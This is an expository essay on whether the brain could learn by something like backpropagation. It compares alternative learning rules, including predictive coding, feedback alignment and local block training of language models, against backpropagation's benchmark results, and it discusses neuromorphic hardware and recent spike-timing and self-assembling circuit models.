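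Their other main example comes from a gambling task with two options, one of which paid out more often. From time to time the better option became the worse one. Brain scans suggested that after a loss people lowered their estimate of the option they had chosen and raised their estimate of the other. A predictive coding network with one hidden neuron reproduced this pattern, while the same network trained with backpropagation did not.

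The gambling result seems less decisive than the result on movement. If the hidden neuron excites one option and inhibits the other, backpropagation can also change the two options' values in opposite directions. A loss on the first option would weaken the input to the hidden neuron, which would lower the value of the first option and raise that of the second. The simulation therefore does not show that backpropagation is incapable of such learning. Backpropagation probably failed there because of the learning rate or the weights the network reached from its random start.

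The models also had some help in both comparisons. The small networks already had the right number of hidden neurons for the situations in the task, whereas a brain has to discover those situations. For the comparisons with experimental data, the team chose each rule's learning rate to match the data as well as possible. This treated the two rules equally, but the models were fitted to known results and did not predict new ones.

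Researchers had already explained the movement and gambling data with more abstract models, in which the brain infers a hidden state of the world from feedback and then learns about that state. Song and colleagues present their network as a way for neurons to carry out this inference. The behaviour is good evidence that people make the inference, but weaker evidence about how their synapses change afterwards. A recurrent network trained by backpropagation might also learn to recognise the blue situation from the push, through its ordinary activity. But the comparison tested backpropagation only in feedforward networks, where feedback about the outcome cannot change a neuron's activity before the weights change.

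Target learning and O'Reilly's temporal-derivative rule could also change the blue neuron's outgoing weights once the push had activated it. Song and colleagues show that prospective configuration is closely related to target propagation. Their results favour a family of rules that includes predictive coding over plain backpropagation in a feedforward network.

Even a predictive coding network doesn't always learn this way. Song and colleagues note that if its weights change during the first few steps of settling, the updates match backpropagation's, and they become prospective only as the activity approaches its final state. If the cortex works like this, what people learn from a mistake may depend on how long the feedback lasts. An experimenter could repeat the movement task with very brief pushes and check whether the red test trial still changes what people do on blue. The result would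 be hard to interpret if neurons kept settling after the push ended, so the experimenter would also need to record their activity.

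## How do the alternatives perform when measured against backpropagation?

Researchers can measure directly how well a learning rule trains an artificial network, though recordings and behaviour cannot yet show which rule a brain uses. They usually train the same network on the same data with backpropagation and compare the results. The best alternatives now come within one or two percentage points of backpropagation's accuracy at recognising objects in photographs, but they either keep much of its mechanism or take far longer. Rules that send no errors back through the network still perform much worse.

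### The case for backpropagation as the yardstick

Backpropagation is fully specified, so two people who apply it to the same network, loss and example will calculate the same slopes. People who compare a learning rule with the brain, however, may use different lists of requirements. Backpropagation also works at the largest scale anyone has tried.

Backpropagation is useful as a control. When a new learning rule does badly, the cause may be the rule, the network or the data. If backpropagation does well in the same network on the same data, the cause must be the rule or how researchers tuned it.

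These reasons support using backpropagation to judge training methods. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) argued for using it to judge theories of the brain too, for a reason like O'Reilly's. People learn complex tasks that have little to do with their evolution, so a candidate rule should be able to learn hard tasks as well as fit the facts about neurons. The team calls the first requirement behavioural realism.

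They considered the objection that poor results on such tasks are a "red herring". A real brain has several kinds of plasticity and a great deal of inherited structure, and a test network may fail because it has neither. They replied that if a plain network learns well, its learning rule is at least not what limits it. If the rule is too weak, adding brain-like features is unlikely to reveal much about brains.

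If this reply is right, a rule's success is more informative than its failure. Training a deep network shows that the rule is strong enough. Failing on a hard task makes it a weaker candidate for the cortex but doesn't exclude it, because it may only need adjusting.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of learning rules should keep the architecture, data, tuning effort and amount of computing the same. Kerjan and colleagues show why with results from a five-layer network that learned to sort small photographs into 1,000 categories. With squared error as the loss, equilibrium propagation got 70.8 percent of new photographs wrong and backpropagation got 70.7 percent wrong. With cross-entropy, a loss that penalises the network for giving the right category a low probability, the figures were 60.0 and 59.8 percent. Changing the loss shifted the error rate by about 11 points,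 while changing the learning rule shifted it by at most 0.2 points. If each rule had been tested with a different loss, the gap between them would have come almost entirely from the loss.

Tuning of the backpropagation baseline can matter just as much. *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (2026) describes a method that trains everything below a language model's output layer without a backward pass, using a few random probes at each step to estimate the slopes. The paper reports perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The new method reached 386.7, while backpropagation reached 149.6 with a matching optimiser and 75.5 in a separate run with its own tuning. The new method's perplexity was therefore 2.6 or 5.1 times as high, depending on which backpropagation run is used for comparison.

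Computing is the hardest of the four to equalise, because a slower rule needs more of it to process the same number of examples. Most of the results below compare rules trained on the same number of examples, which shows how much a rule gets out of its data but gives the slower rule more computing. A comparison with equal computing, in which the slower rule sees fewer examples, is closer to what an engineer would want to know.

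### Good on small images, poor on large ones

Until 2018, nobody had tested the biologically motivated rules on the tasks that had made deep learning famous. Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and several versions of target propagation on the image collections MNIST (small handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in 10 categories) and ImageNet (more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 categories).

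To be fair to the alternatives, they searched by hand for architectures that suited target propagation, then trained the same networks with the other rules. For each rule they tried 60 random combinations of settings, such as step sizes, and kept the best. In most of the tests, they replaced convolutional layers with layers that had the same local connections but separate weights for each position in an image, because no known process in the brain could keep the weights equal at every position.

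On the small images, several of the alternatives came close to backpropagation. On ImageNet, feedback alignment got 93.1 percent of the test images wrong, and the best version of target propagation got 98.3 percent wrong. Guessing at random would get 99.9 percent wrong. Backpropagation got 71.4 percent wrong in the same kind of network, which has no shared weights, and 63.9 percent wrong in a convolutional network, which does. Giving up shared weights raised backpropagation's error rate by 7.5 points, and replacing backpropagation with feedback alignment raised the error rate by another 21.7.

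Bartunov and colleagues thought it was too early to conclude that target propagation could never work on ImageNet, since deeper networks might need more careful tuning. They could not test direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error straight to every layer, because its feedback connections would not fit in their graphics processor's memory.

*Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* reports performance comparable to backpropagation's for the rule that meets all five of the paper's requirements, on tasks including image classification and character-by-character text prediction. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026) reports accuracy within two percentage points of backpropagation's on part of MNIST, in networks of up to four hidden layers. In 2018, rules with similar records on small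 tasks did badly on ImageNet. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still a good reason to discount success on small images.

### How later rules closed the gap on ImageNet

Feedback alignment improved once researchers made its feedback less random. Four months after Bartunov and colleagues' paper, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) tested feedback connections that had the same signs as the forward weights but not the same sizes. In Al Mubasher and Awad's survey of the best published result for each family of rules, this method comes within a few percent of backpropagation on ImageNet. Methods that train the feedback weights to match the forward ones do better still. One of them, Weight Mirror, ended half a percentage point behind backpropagation in a 50-layer network.

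In June 2026, Kerjan and colleagues used equilibrium propagation, which compares how a network settles with and without a slight push on its output, to train a 10-layer predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet. Earlier work with either method had gone no further than ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 pixels across, or a smaller collection with 200 categories. The right category was missing from the new network's five best guesses for 13.23 percent of the test images, a measure called top-5 error, compared with 12.20 percent when the same network was trained with backpropagation.

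Much of the improvement came from how Kerjan and colleagues pushed the output. Researchers usually train predictive coding networks by clamping the output to the target or part of the way towards it. Kerjan and colleagues instead nudged it along the slope of a chosen loss. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the two methods did about equally well. On the shrunken ImageNet pictures, nudging with cross-entropy did much better than either clamping or nudging with squared error. Nudging seems to have helped mainly because it let the team choose a loss that suits a task with many categories. Clamping doesn't allow that choice, and its updates don't in general follow the gradient of any loss, even when the push is very weak.

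They also used the centred scheme, which reduces bias by using a pair of opposite nudges. The bias then shrinks in proportion to β², where β is the nudge's strength, rather than in proportion to β as it does with a single nudge. On full ImageNet, however, a scheme that takes less computation, nudging once per example in a random direction, had a top-5 error of 14.02 percent, less than a percentage point worse than the centred scheme's.

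The team also had to choose the order in which to update the layers as the network settled. Updating them all at once worked badly, so the team alternated between even-numbered and odd-numbered layers. An error at the output could then travel two layers in each round, and ten rounds were enough for the network to settle.

All this settling takes a long time. Training on a single graphics processor took 18 days with the centred scheme and 10 days with the single-nudge scheme. Backpropagation took 36 hours, a twelfth of the centred scheme's time. Both rules were given 50 passes through the data, not equal amounts of computing. In 18 days, backpropagation could have trained a considerably larger network, and probably a more accurate one. Faster code would narrow the difference, and a physical device that settled by itself might remove it, but Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether predictive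 coding networks could run efficiently on such a device.

The network is also modest by the standards of 2026. Its first guess is right for 66 percent of the images, and its top-5 error is slightly lower than the 15.3 percent of AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in 2012. Al Mubasher and Awad list a spiking neural network, trained with a form of backpropagation, that is right for 86 percent. The largest language models have thousands of times as many weights as either network.

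The table gives top-1 error on full ImageNet, the percentage of images where the network's first guess is wrong. The figures for Weight Mirror, product feedback alignment (another way to align feedback with the forward weights) and Forward-Forward come from Al Mubasher and Awad's survey.

| Rule | Network | Error (%) | Backpropagation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target propagation, best version (2018) | 8 layers, unshared weights | 98.3 | 71.4 |
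| Feedback alignment (2018) | 8 layers, unshared weights | 93.1 | 71.4 |
| Weight Mirror (2019) | ResNet-50 | 23.4 | 22.9 |
| Product feedback alignment, better version (2024) | ResNet-18 | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| Forward-Forward, best version (2025) | its own design | 73.8 | 23.8 (in ResNet-50) |
| Equilibrium propagation with predictive coding (2026) | 10 layers, convolutional | 33.8 | 32.4 |

The rules that perform nearly as well as backpropagation all approximate its gradient well. Weight Mirror and product feedback alignment still send errors backwards through a separate set of connections. The 2026 result shows that equilibrium propagation's approximation stays good enough through ten layers on a hard task. That doesn't make the network more like a cortex, because errors still travel back through the forward weights.

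Forward-Forward, in which no layer receives a signal from the layers above, is about 50 points behind, though in a different network. *The Price of Locality* (2026) examines why Forward-Forward underperforms.

### Local learning in language models

Language models are a harder test in some ways, because they are larger and predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a long context. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse such a model performs if errors can't travel all the way back through it.

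They cut each model into two or four blocks of equal depth. Activity still passed forward from block to block, but no error passed back across a boundary. Each block except the last got a small extra network, called an auxiliary head, which predicted the next token from the block's output. They used the head's error to train the block and discarded the heads after training. Learning inside each block still relied on ordinary backpropagation, so the method tests how far back errors need to travel but not whether a network can do without backpropagation.

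The team trained models of two sizes, one with about 125 million weights on 2.7 billion tokens and the other with about 400 million weights on 7.5 billion tokens. The loss is the average surprisal of the next token, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). With end-to-end backpropagation, the smaller model reached a loss of 2.771 and the larger one 2.418. The table shows how much local training added to these losses.

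| Auxiliary head | Smaller model, 2 blocks | Smaller model, 4 blocks | Larger model, 2 blocks | Larger model, 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.046 | 0.132 | 0.041 | 0.112 |
| With a Transformer layer | 0.028 | 0.078 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| The same, first head predicts two tokens ahead | 0.017 | 0.074 | 0.027 | 0.062 |

A gap of 0.062 nats means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability about 6 percent lower than the end-to-end model does. The random-probe method described earlier loses much more. Its perplexity of 386.7 puts it 0.95 nats behind the weaker backpropagation run and 1.63 behind the better one, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different text. Keeping exact gradients within a block preserves most of what backpropagation achieves.

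Going from two blocks to four more than doubled the gap with every kind of head. The gap would probably be much larger if each of the larger model's 24 layers had to learn by itself, though Moon and colleagues did not test this. There is no clear trend with model size. As the model grew, the gap shrank slightly with four blocks, but with two blocks it grew slightly for two of the three heads.

Local training may fall short because each block learns to predict the next token as well as it can by itself and does little to prepare useful features for the blocks above. Moon and colleagues call this representation myopia. With heads that predicted only the next token, the first of four blocks reached almost the same loss as the whole stack. Training the first block to predict two tokens ahead reduced the gap, perhaps because it then kept information that the later blocks could use. Training all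 the blocks to do so gave a worse result than training none of them to do so.

These figures make local learning look somewhat better than it is. Both methods trained on the same amount of text, but the auxiliary heads needed extra computing, 48 percent more for the best four-block version of the larger model. With that extra computing, the backpropagation model could have trained for longer. The team also ran each configuration only once, although most of the gaps are far larger than the variation of about 0.0025 nats they measured between runs.

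### The threshold that no strictly local rule had crossed

In August 2026, Al Mubasher and Awad concluded that the largest systems all depend on backpropagation or something close to it. To overturn this conclusion, they wrote, a strictly local rule would have to match backpropagation's accuracy on full-size ImageNet or in a GPT-class language model, using a similar amount of computing for training. By "strictly local" they mean that the rule sends no error signal back through the network, whether the feedback weights are copied, random or learned. No published rule had met this test when they finished searching the literature in June 2026.

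Their survey doesn't include Kerjan and colleagues' result, so its entry listing full ImageNet as out of reach for both equilibrium propagation and predictive coding is out of date. The conclusion still holds, because errors in Kerjan and colleagues' network spread backwards from layer to layer, training took twelve times as long as with backpropagation, and accuracy was still slightly lower. Moon and colleagues' models don't change the conclusion either, since they use backpropagation within each block and perform worse than end-to-end training. Later work shows no sign of a breakthrough. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (November 2026) describes hand-designed local rules as successful "in specific settings".

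"Strictly local" is narrower here than the usual sense of "local". Predictive coding is local in the usual sense but not strictly local, because feedback carries errors to the neurons. A brain might well do the same, and the neuron-specific signals that Francioni and colleagues found in mice suggest that the cortex has some feedback of this kind. The threshold is therefore useful for measuring how well engineers can do without error feedback, but it is a poor test of theories of the cortex, since many of them include such feedback.

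### Were the networks and chips chosen to suit backpropagation?

Engineers have spent decades finding architectures, starting weights and step-size rules that work well with backpropagation, so an alternative that has to use the same ones may be at a disadvantage. Bartunov and colleagues raised this possibility. They found that target propagation worked badly with pooling, a standard way of shrinking an image between layers. Earlier work had found that the method did better with an older activation function than with the rectified linear units most engineers now use.

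The objection has some merit, but their own experiment weakens it. Backpropagation did far better than target propagation on ImageNet, even in architectures they chose to suit target propagation.

*Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (Hamzaoui and Baghdadi, 2025) describes a program that searches for networks suited to alternatives to backpropagation, choosing both the operation and the learning rule for each part of a network. The available rules included feedback alignment and several versions in which the feedback has the same signs as the forward weights. The best network classified 95.2 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 91.8 percent for a standard 56-layer network trained with one of the same-sign rules. A network found by searching on CIFAR-10 classified 60.5 percent of ImageNet images correctly.

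That is a large improvement on the 7 percent that feedback alignment reached in 2018, so architecture clearly matters. It is still about 16 points below a standard 50-layer network trained with backpropagation, though the two networks differ in more than their learning rules. Part of the improvement also came from the same-sign rules, which require the sign of every forward weight and so rely on a partial form of weight transport.

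The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the phrase "hardware lottery" for when a research idea succeeds because it suits the available machines. Graphics processors work best when multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, which is most of what backpropagation does. Al Mubasher and Awad argue that backpropagation dominates partly for this reason, and that rules with sparse, irregular, local updates run inefficiently on the same processors.

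Unsuitable hardware can make a rule slow, but it can't directly make the rule less accurate after seeing the same examples. A graphics processor would calculate the same updates as a machine built for the rule, only more slowly. The right device might cut Kerjan and colleagues' 18 days to very little, but feedback alignment's error would still be 93 percent. Hardware may still have affected accuracy indirectly, because researchers can try many more settings and designs for a rule that runs quickly.

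Intel's Loihi, a chip designed to work more like neurons, did more than a thousand times better than conventional methods on one kind of sparse coding problem, on a measure that combines energy and time. But it was performing a fixed computation, not training a deep network. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, engineers usually train large spiking networks on graphics processors with a version of backpropagation and then move them to such chips. The chips can apply simple local learning rules while they run, but nobody has a local rule that would let them train a deep network well.

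### What accuracy on a fixed dataset leaves out

An animal has to learn on little energy, from a continuous stream of experience and often from few examples. A test that trains a network on a million labelled pictures, shuffled and repeated 50 times, measures none of this. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (Innocenti, 2025) notes that backpropagation also uses memory and energy to store the forward pass, which such a test would miss too.

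The alternatives' clearest measured advantage is lower memory use. In Moon and colleagues' study, splitting the larger model into four blocks cut the memory each processor needed from 29.2 to 15.8 gibibytes with the best heads. Processors holding different blocks also no longer had to wait for errors from one another, which would help in training a model across many loosely connected machines. The random-probe method used 34.5 percent less memory than backpropagation, but each training step took 3.2 times as long and the resulting model was much worse.

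Energy savings are mostly still predictions. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* suggests that local rules may save energy on suitable hardware where moving data between layers is the bottleneck. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations* estimates the computing and memory its method would need on a chip, but leaves measuring power, speed and area to future work.

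Researchers had suggested that predictive coding would learn faster than backpropagation and do better at continual learning and at learning from each example as it arrives, but Innocenti notes that these advantages "have not been consistently observed". Innocenti's own work made it possible to train predictive coding networks with more than 100 layers on simple classification tasks.

Another claimed advantage is resistance to adversarial attacks, small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. Hamzaoui and Baghdadi report that their networks resist these attacks better than networks trained with backpropagation. This result may overstate the networks' robustness, because many such attacks use the gradient to find the most damaging change. If the attacking program calculates the gradient through the network's inexact feedback weights, the gradient will be poor and the network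 will look more robust than it is. Better evidence comes from an earlier study they cite, which also found robustness against attackers with only limited access to the network.

In one small test, an alternative to backpropagation was more accurate and used less computation. *Forward-Only Learning for Shared-Kernel Wavelet Neural Networks without Backpropagation* (2026) describes a network that learns to reconstruct photographs using only forward passes. Over ten runs, its average error was 4.0 percent lower than backpropagation's, and its worst run beat backpropagation's best. It evaluated training images 19.7 million times, against 76.8 million for backpropagation, which also needed backward passes. The network reuses the same small filters throughout, so it probably has few weights to adjust, which is when learning without a backward pass is easiest. The result shows that backpropagation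 isn't always the best choice, but it provides little evidence about large networks.

Backpropagation can still serve as the yardstick, because researchers can run it on a stream of examples, on a small dataset or under an energy limit, and compare the alternatives with it under the same conditions. Al Mubasher and Awad call for benchmarks that report accuracy together with locality, behaviour over time, memory and energy. Results in that form would show the merit of a rule that lost two points of accuracy but needed a hundredth of the energy.

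### Is closeness to the gradient the right goal?

A deeper objection is that the brain may not follow the gradient at all. Some forms of target learning, for instance, approximate a method that also uses the curvature of the loss. If the cortex does something similar, a rule may differ from backpropagation because it is more like the brain, and scoring it by its distance from the gradient would penalise it for that similarity.

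This objection applies to studies that compare a rule's updates with backpropagation's, but much less to studies that compare how well the trained networks perform, since a rule can make different updates and still do as well or better. Innocenti's analysis suggests how that might happen. In predictive coding, neurons adjust their activity before the weights change. Innocenti shows that this implicitly uses curvature, which in some networks makes it easier for the weights to reach a good solution.

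On hard tasks, methods that stay close to the gradient have mostly done better so far. Feedback alignment improved as its feedback became more like the forward weights. Predictive coding did better on tasks with many categories when a weak nudge along the slope of a loss replaced clamping. In 2018 the worst results came from target propagation, which doesn't send gradients back through most of the network. These are only a few cases, and all of them come from networks and training methods that researchers developed with gradients in mind. They don't show that the brain follows the gradient, but they do mean that anyone who proposes a different goal should show that it can train a deep network.

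Matching backpropagation on every task would not be enough to make a rule a good theory of the cortex. Backpropagation has the best record, but the brain can't carry it out literally. Performance can count against rules that are too weak to explain what people learn, but choosing among the rest depends on evidence from neurons.

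## Should research on the brain and on new learning algorithms proceed in parallel?

Engineers can already test how well a learning rule trains a network, but choosing among theories of the cortex requires evidence from neurons that we don't yet have. Researchers could find out how the brain learns before comparing rules with it, judge rules by performance alone, or study the brain and test rules at the same time.

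### Brain first

Qianli Liao, a postdoctoral fellow at MIT, argues for putting the brain first. In *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*, Michalowski (2026) reports Liao's view that devices to restore speech or movement depend on knowing the rules by which neurons affect one another. "That's not achievable by just designing a circuit that works very well," Liao said. Liao overstates the case, since the mice in the interface experiment controlled a working device although nobody knew their learning rule. But a doctor who wants to know why ageing or disease disrupts learning needs to know the rule that brains use, which a better algorithm for computers won't provide.

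Another argument is that people tend to explain the brain in terms of their latest technology. Axios' *Looking to AI to understand how we learn* reported this concern in 2019, when theorists were publishing many papers on how a brain might approximate backpropagation. The psychologist Gary Marcus suspected them of "shoehorning the technology they know right now" into their accounts of the brain. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording called the experimental evidence for backpropagation "thin". The mouse experiment has since added evidence for neuron-specific teaching signals, though not for backpropagation in particular.

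None of these researchers asks others to stop designing learning rules, and Liao also designs them. Studying the brain first and designing learning rules only afterward would be hard, because an experimenter who records thousands of neurons needs a theory to decide which signals to compare.

It is also unclear how much neuroscientists would have to settle first. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that the brain's algorithms depend heavily on biology but on surprisingly few details of it. Two of these details are that firing rates can't be negative and that the brain has limited energy. Suppose two neurons must represent two independent facts, each true half the time. Each neuron could represent one fact, firing at a rate of 1 when it is true and 0 otherwise, or both neurons could respond to mixtures of the two. A later layer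 can read either code equally well, so nothing favors one over the other in an ordinary artificial network. But an even mixture (a 45-degree rotation of the first code) would require negative rates unless one neuron had a higher baseline. With that baseline, the average squared firing rate, a rough measure of energy use, is 50 percent higher than in the first code. A brain that saves energy should therefore give each fact its own neuron.

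Whittington and Dorrell say that models with such constraints predict brain responses down to single neurons. But their argument is about what a trained brain computes, and identifying how it learned may take more detail.

### Performance alone

The opposite policy is to judge learning algorithms by performance alone. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis came close to it in 2023, when they doubted that further inspiration from the brain would improve AI much. The policy is practical because researchers can measure accuracy, speed and energy use without knowing how neurons learn. The record also favours it. Al Mubasher and Awad describe how engineers have greatly diversified the ways networks compute while still training the largest ones with backpropagation or close relatives. O'Reilly calls backpropagation's superiority "essentially an open-and-shut case", but treats it as evidence about the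 neocortex, which a strict performance-only policy would not do.

Performance tests can only rank existing methods on existing machines, and they don't show how people learn. Despite its title, Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) suggests that the brain's varied cells and complex networks could show how to improve AI.

### Both at once

Guillaume Etter argues in *The brain as a blueprint* that the two lines of research should proceed in parallel. Etter wants researchers to keep turning new findings about the brain into artificial models, both to advance machine learning and to test theories of the brain. *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (Sussillo, 2026) traces how neuroscience and AI diverged and considers where they might still meet.

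Etter also argues that when a feature of the brain fails to help an AI model, the failure often reflects a gap in our understanding of the brain. That may sometimes be true, but the feature may also suit current hardware badly or solve a problem that the model doesn't have, so neuroscientists can learn little from a failure alone. A success can be more informative. For example, Etter cites networks that obey Dale's law and learn as efficiently as ordinary ones, provided that inhibition centres and standardises the excitatory signals. Experimenters can look for inhibitory cells that do this in the brain.

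Studying the brain and new learning algorithms in parallel is more attractive than running two separate research programmes only if each line of work helps the other. In the best example so far, Francioni and colleagues chose where to record and what to compare with the cell body based on theories that placed a neuron's error in its apical dendrite.

An earlier collaboration, which Axios described, asked a less specific question. Three scientists in Toronto and one from DeepMind showed mice a regular pattern of moving shapes for hours, then made a shape move the wrong way. Preliminary results suggested that a certain signal passed between neurons only when the pattern was broken. But any brain that notices surprises might produce such a signal, whatever its learning rule. The interface experiment could reveal more because the experimenters knew which way each neuron should change.

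In February 2026, Liao, Ziyin and colleagues cited the experiments in mouse cortex as a reason to study circuits that carry neuron-specific errors, in *A Cortical Motif for Learning with Vectorized Errors*. The same group had introduced a circuit of this kind in December 2024, in *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*. Mark Harnett, who led the mouse team, co-wrote both theory papers, so ideas could pass easily between the experiment and the theory.

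### Why chip designers need local rules anyway

Engineers who build low-energy hardware have a reason to study local rules regardless of how the brain learns. A neuromorphic chip has physical circuits that act as neurons and synapses. Its forward and backward connections are separate components, so keeping their weights equal means moving data across the chip, which takes time and energy. If the components are analog, copying the weights isn't enough, because manufacturing differences give the same stored weight a stronger effect in one place than in another, and the components drift over time.

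Mihai Petrovici leads a group at the University of Bern that wants to know how a network can learn when each connection uses only the information available where it is. In the university's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026), he says, "Our goal is not to replace backpropagation on conventional computers." A learning rule that could train a chip whose connections have only local information would be just as useful even if neuroscientists showed that the cortex sends no errors backwards.

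This motive doesn't justify every rule called biologically plausible. A chip designer can ignore Dale's law or schedule a separate phase for adjusting feedback if that makes the chip work better. The main requirements the two motives share are local information and tolerance of noisy, uneven components.

### Spike-based alignment learning

The Bern group's latest rule serves both brain research and the development of new learning algorithms. It lets a feedback synapse match the strength of a forward one without any signal that reports that strength. The group had already done this with fluctuating firing rates, but the new rule uses spikes. Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2025) first described it in a preprint, *Weight transport through spike timing for robust local gradients*, and the university announced its publication in *Nature Communications* in September 2026.

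Suppose neurons A and B excite each other, but the connection from A to B is stronger. Both also fire at random because of noise. After A fires, B tends to follow quickly. After B fires, A tends to take longer. Both synapses have access to the same two spike trains, so the difference in timing is available at each of them. The synapse then changes as follows, where Δt is the interval between the two spikes and τ is a time constant:

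- if the sending neuron fires first: Δw = −η × exp(−Δt/τ)
- if the receiving neuron fires first: Δw = +η × exp(−Δt/τ)

This rule reverses the signs of the textbook timing curve. Suppose τ is 10 milliseconds, B fires 5 milliseconds after A, and A fires 15 milliseconds after B. The synapse from A to B changes by η × (−0.61 + 0.22), or about −0.38η, and the synapse from B to A changes by +0.38η. The stronger connection weakens and the weaker one grows until the intervals are equal on average. If only the feedback synapse follows this rule, it changes until it matches the forward synapse in strength, and another rule can train the forward synapse on the task.

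Gierlich and colleagues tried the rule on a simulated chain of two pyramidal neurons that had to copy a teacher. In one run the feedback started with the wrong sign, as in the two-weight network with b = −1, and the first forward weight moved the wrong way for about five passes through the data, until the feedback changed sign and the weight recovered. Overall, the circuit learned as well as one with copied weights, whereas fixed random feedback often failed.

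They also tested the rule on CIFAR-10, where it gave 79.6 percent accuracy, against 69.5 percent for feedback alignment and 83.8 percent for backpropagation. An ordinary convolutional network learned to recognise the photographs in software, while a separate spiking network worked out feedback weights for its last three layers before each pass through the data. The convolutional layers kept random feedback, which probably explains part of the gap to backpropagation. The test shows that spike timing can align feedback well enough to be useful in a larger network, but not that it can train a spiking network from end to end.

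If the brain uses this rule, some synapses should have the reversed timing curve, and feedback connections should come to have a similar influence to forward connections, possibly during sleep. Gierlich and colleagues note that the reversed curve is compatible with observations from human cortex. This is weak support because the observations predate the theory and timing curves change with the calcium level.

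Measuring single synapses can't show whether the rule holds, because the rule equalises each neuron's total effect on the other, including indirect effects through inhibitory cells. The evidence that paired cortical connections don't match closely in strength or sign therefore doesn't refute it. With realistic synaptic responses, some mismatch also remains when the two neurons have different baseline firing rates. Gierlich and colleagues say that existing data can neither confirm nor refute such mechanisms, and that experimental collaborations have begun to collect better data.

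The rule also assumes that pairs of neurons already influence each other in both directions. It explains how feedback could reach the right strength, but not how a developing brain would form the connections.

### Random connections that become a learning circuit

Liao and colleagues at MIT, in a paper whose final version appeared in *PNAS* on October 9, 2026, argue that a model is biologically plausible only if biology could have built it without a designer. They treat plausibility as a matter of degree. Most alternatives to backpropagation let the weights organise themselves but assume that the circuit that adjusts them already exists.

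Their self-assembling motif has two streams of neurons. One carries activity upwards and the other carries errors downwards. Connections within a stream make neurons fire, while connections between the streams only deliver teaching signals. All four kinds of connection (up, down, and across in each direction) start at random strengths and learn, and the streams can differ in size. Each connection changes by

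Δw = η × (signal at the receiving neuron) × (activity of the sending neuron) − γw

where γ makes unused connections fade. For connections within a stream, the signal comes from the other stream. For connections between streams, it is the receiving neuron's own activity, which makes the rule Hebbian.

The team proved that connections across the streams come to match. When two neurons, one in each stream, connect in both directions, the product of their activities is the same for both connections. If both connections learn at the same rate, this product cancels out of the difference between their strengths, so the difference decays. With a decay rate of γ = 0.01 per step, it falls to 37 percent of its starting value after 100 steps and to less than 1 percent after 500.

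The equal learning rates matter. If one direction learned twice as fast at every synapse, the connections would end up in a fixed ratio of two to one, which would do little harm. If the rates varied from synapse to synapse, the connections would match less closely. Gierlich and colleagues raise this objection to an older method that also relies on equal updates and decay, and uneven updates made that method fail in their simulations.

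To guarantee that errors reach the right neurons, the whole downward route must match the upward one, not just the connections between the streams. If it does, then by the theorem each forward update is the gradient step multiplied by a learned matrix, apart from the decay term. That matrix can never turn the step uphill, but it can shrink the step to zero in some directions. In a commentary on the paper, Huh warns that the network might then stop learning about some features of its input.

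Liao and colleagues did not prove that the downward route comes to match the forward one. In a stable run with three hidden layers, the mismatch fell in most layers. In a run with four hidden layers, which they chose to illustrate failure, it rose sharply in an early layer and training diverged. Huh points out that small routing errors build up as feedback passes through more layers. The downward stream also introduces error because it ignores whether a forward neuron is silent, whereas backpropagation would stop the error signal at that neuron.

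The motif beat backpropagation on six of seven small image collections, by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points, and lost by 0.05 on the seventh. These margins are small given that the team tried 64 combinations of the method's four learning rates. The networks were also simple. On CIFAR-10, the motif classified 51.9 percent of images correctly and backpropagation 50.4 percent, far below the 83.8 percent that backpropagation reached in the Bern group's convolutional network. The results show that a partly self-organised circuit can train a shallow network, but do not show whether it could train a deep one.

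A further experiment shows that the connections across the streams matter. The network did as well as one trained with backpropagation when all four kinds of connections could learn, but no better than a linear model, at about 40 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, when only the forward connections could.

Michalowski describes the network as building its own learning machinery, but the designers supplied the two streams, the learning rule, the error signal and the order in which the streams run. In companion work, the team dropped the two streams and let an evolutionary process add and remove connections in a randomly wired pool of neurons. The pool still learned well, though the designers fixed where the error signal entered.

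Liao and colleagues list five predictions for the cortex:

- circuits with all four kinds of plastic connection should be common;
- a synapse's change should depend on activity at other synapses on the same neuron;
- connections between the streams should start at random and organise themselves during development and learning;
- feedback pathways should differ electrically from forward ones, perhaps with different time constants;
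- feedback connections should outnumber forward ones, because the simulations worked best with five to eight times as many.

Several of these would not distinguish the motif from its alternatives. Experimenters already know that many feedback synapses are plastic and that some feedback pathways are very large, and the brain may use feedback for attention or context as well as for learning. The team's comparison with other rules is more useful. It is based on whether each of the four kinds of connection exists and whether it is plastic. Feedback alignment requires only the upward and downward connections, and only the upward ones change during learning, so finding plastic connections of all four kinds would be evidence against it.

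The boldest assumption is that the connections between the streams teach neurons without making them fire. Huh notes that nobody has directly shown a cortical connection that does this. Liao and colleagues suggest that feedback from layer 5 to layers 2 and 3 works this way, but they offer this layout only as an example, so an experiment that ruled it out would not refute the general theory.

### The risks of doing both

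Money and researchers' time are limited. A group that spends two years tuning a learning rule on photographs hasn't spent that time measuring synapses. If the rule could run a low-energy chip, the work may still be worthwhile. If the rule is meant only to explain the brain, its value depends on whether anyone can test it there.

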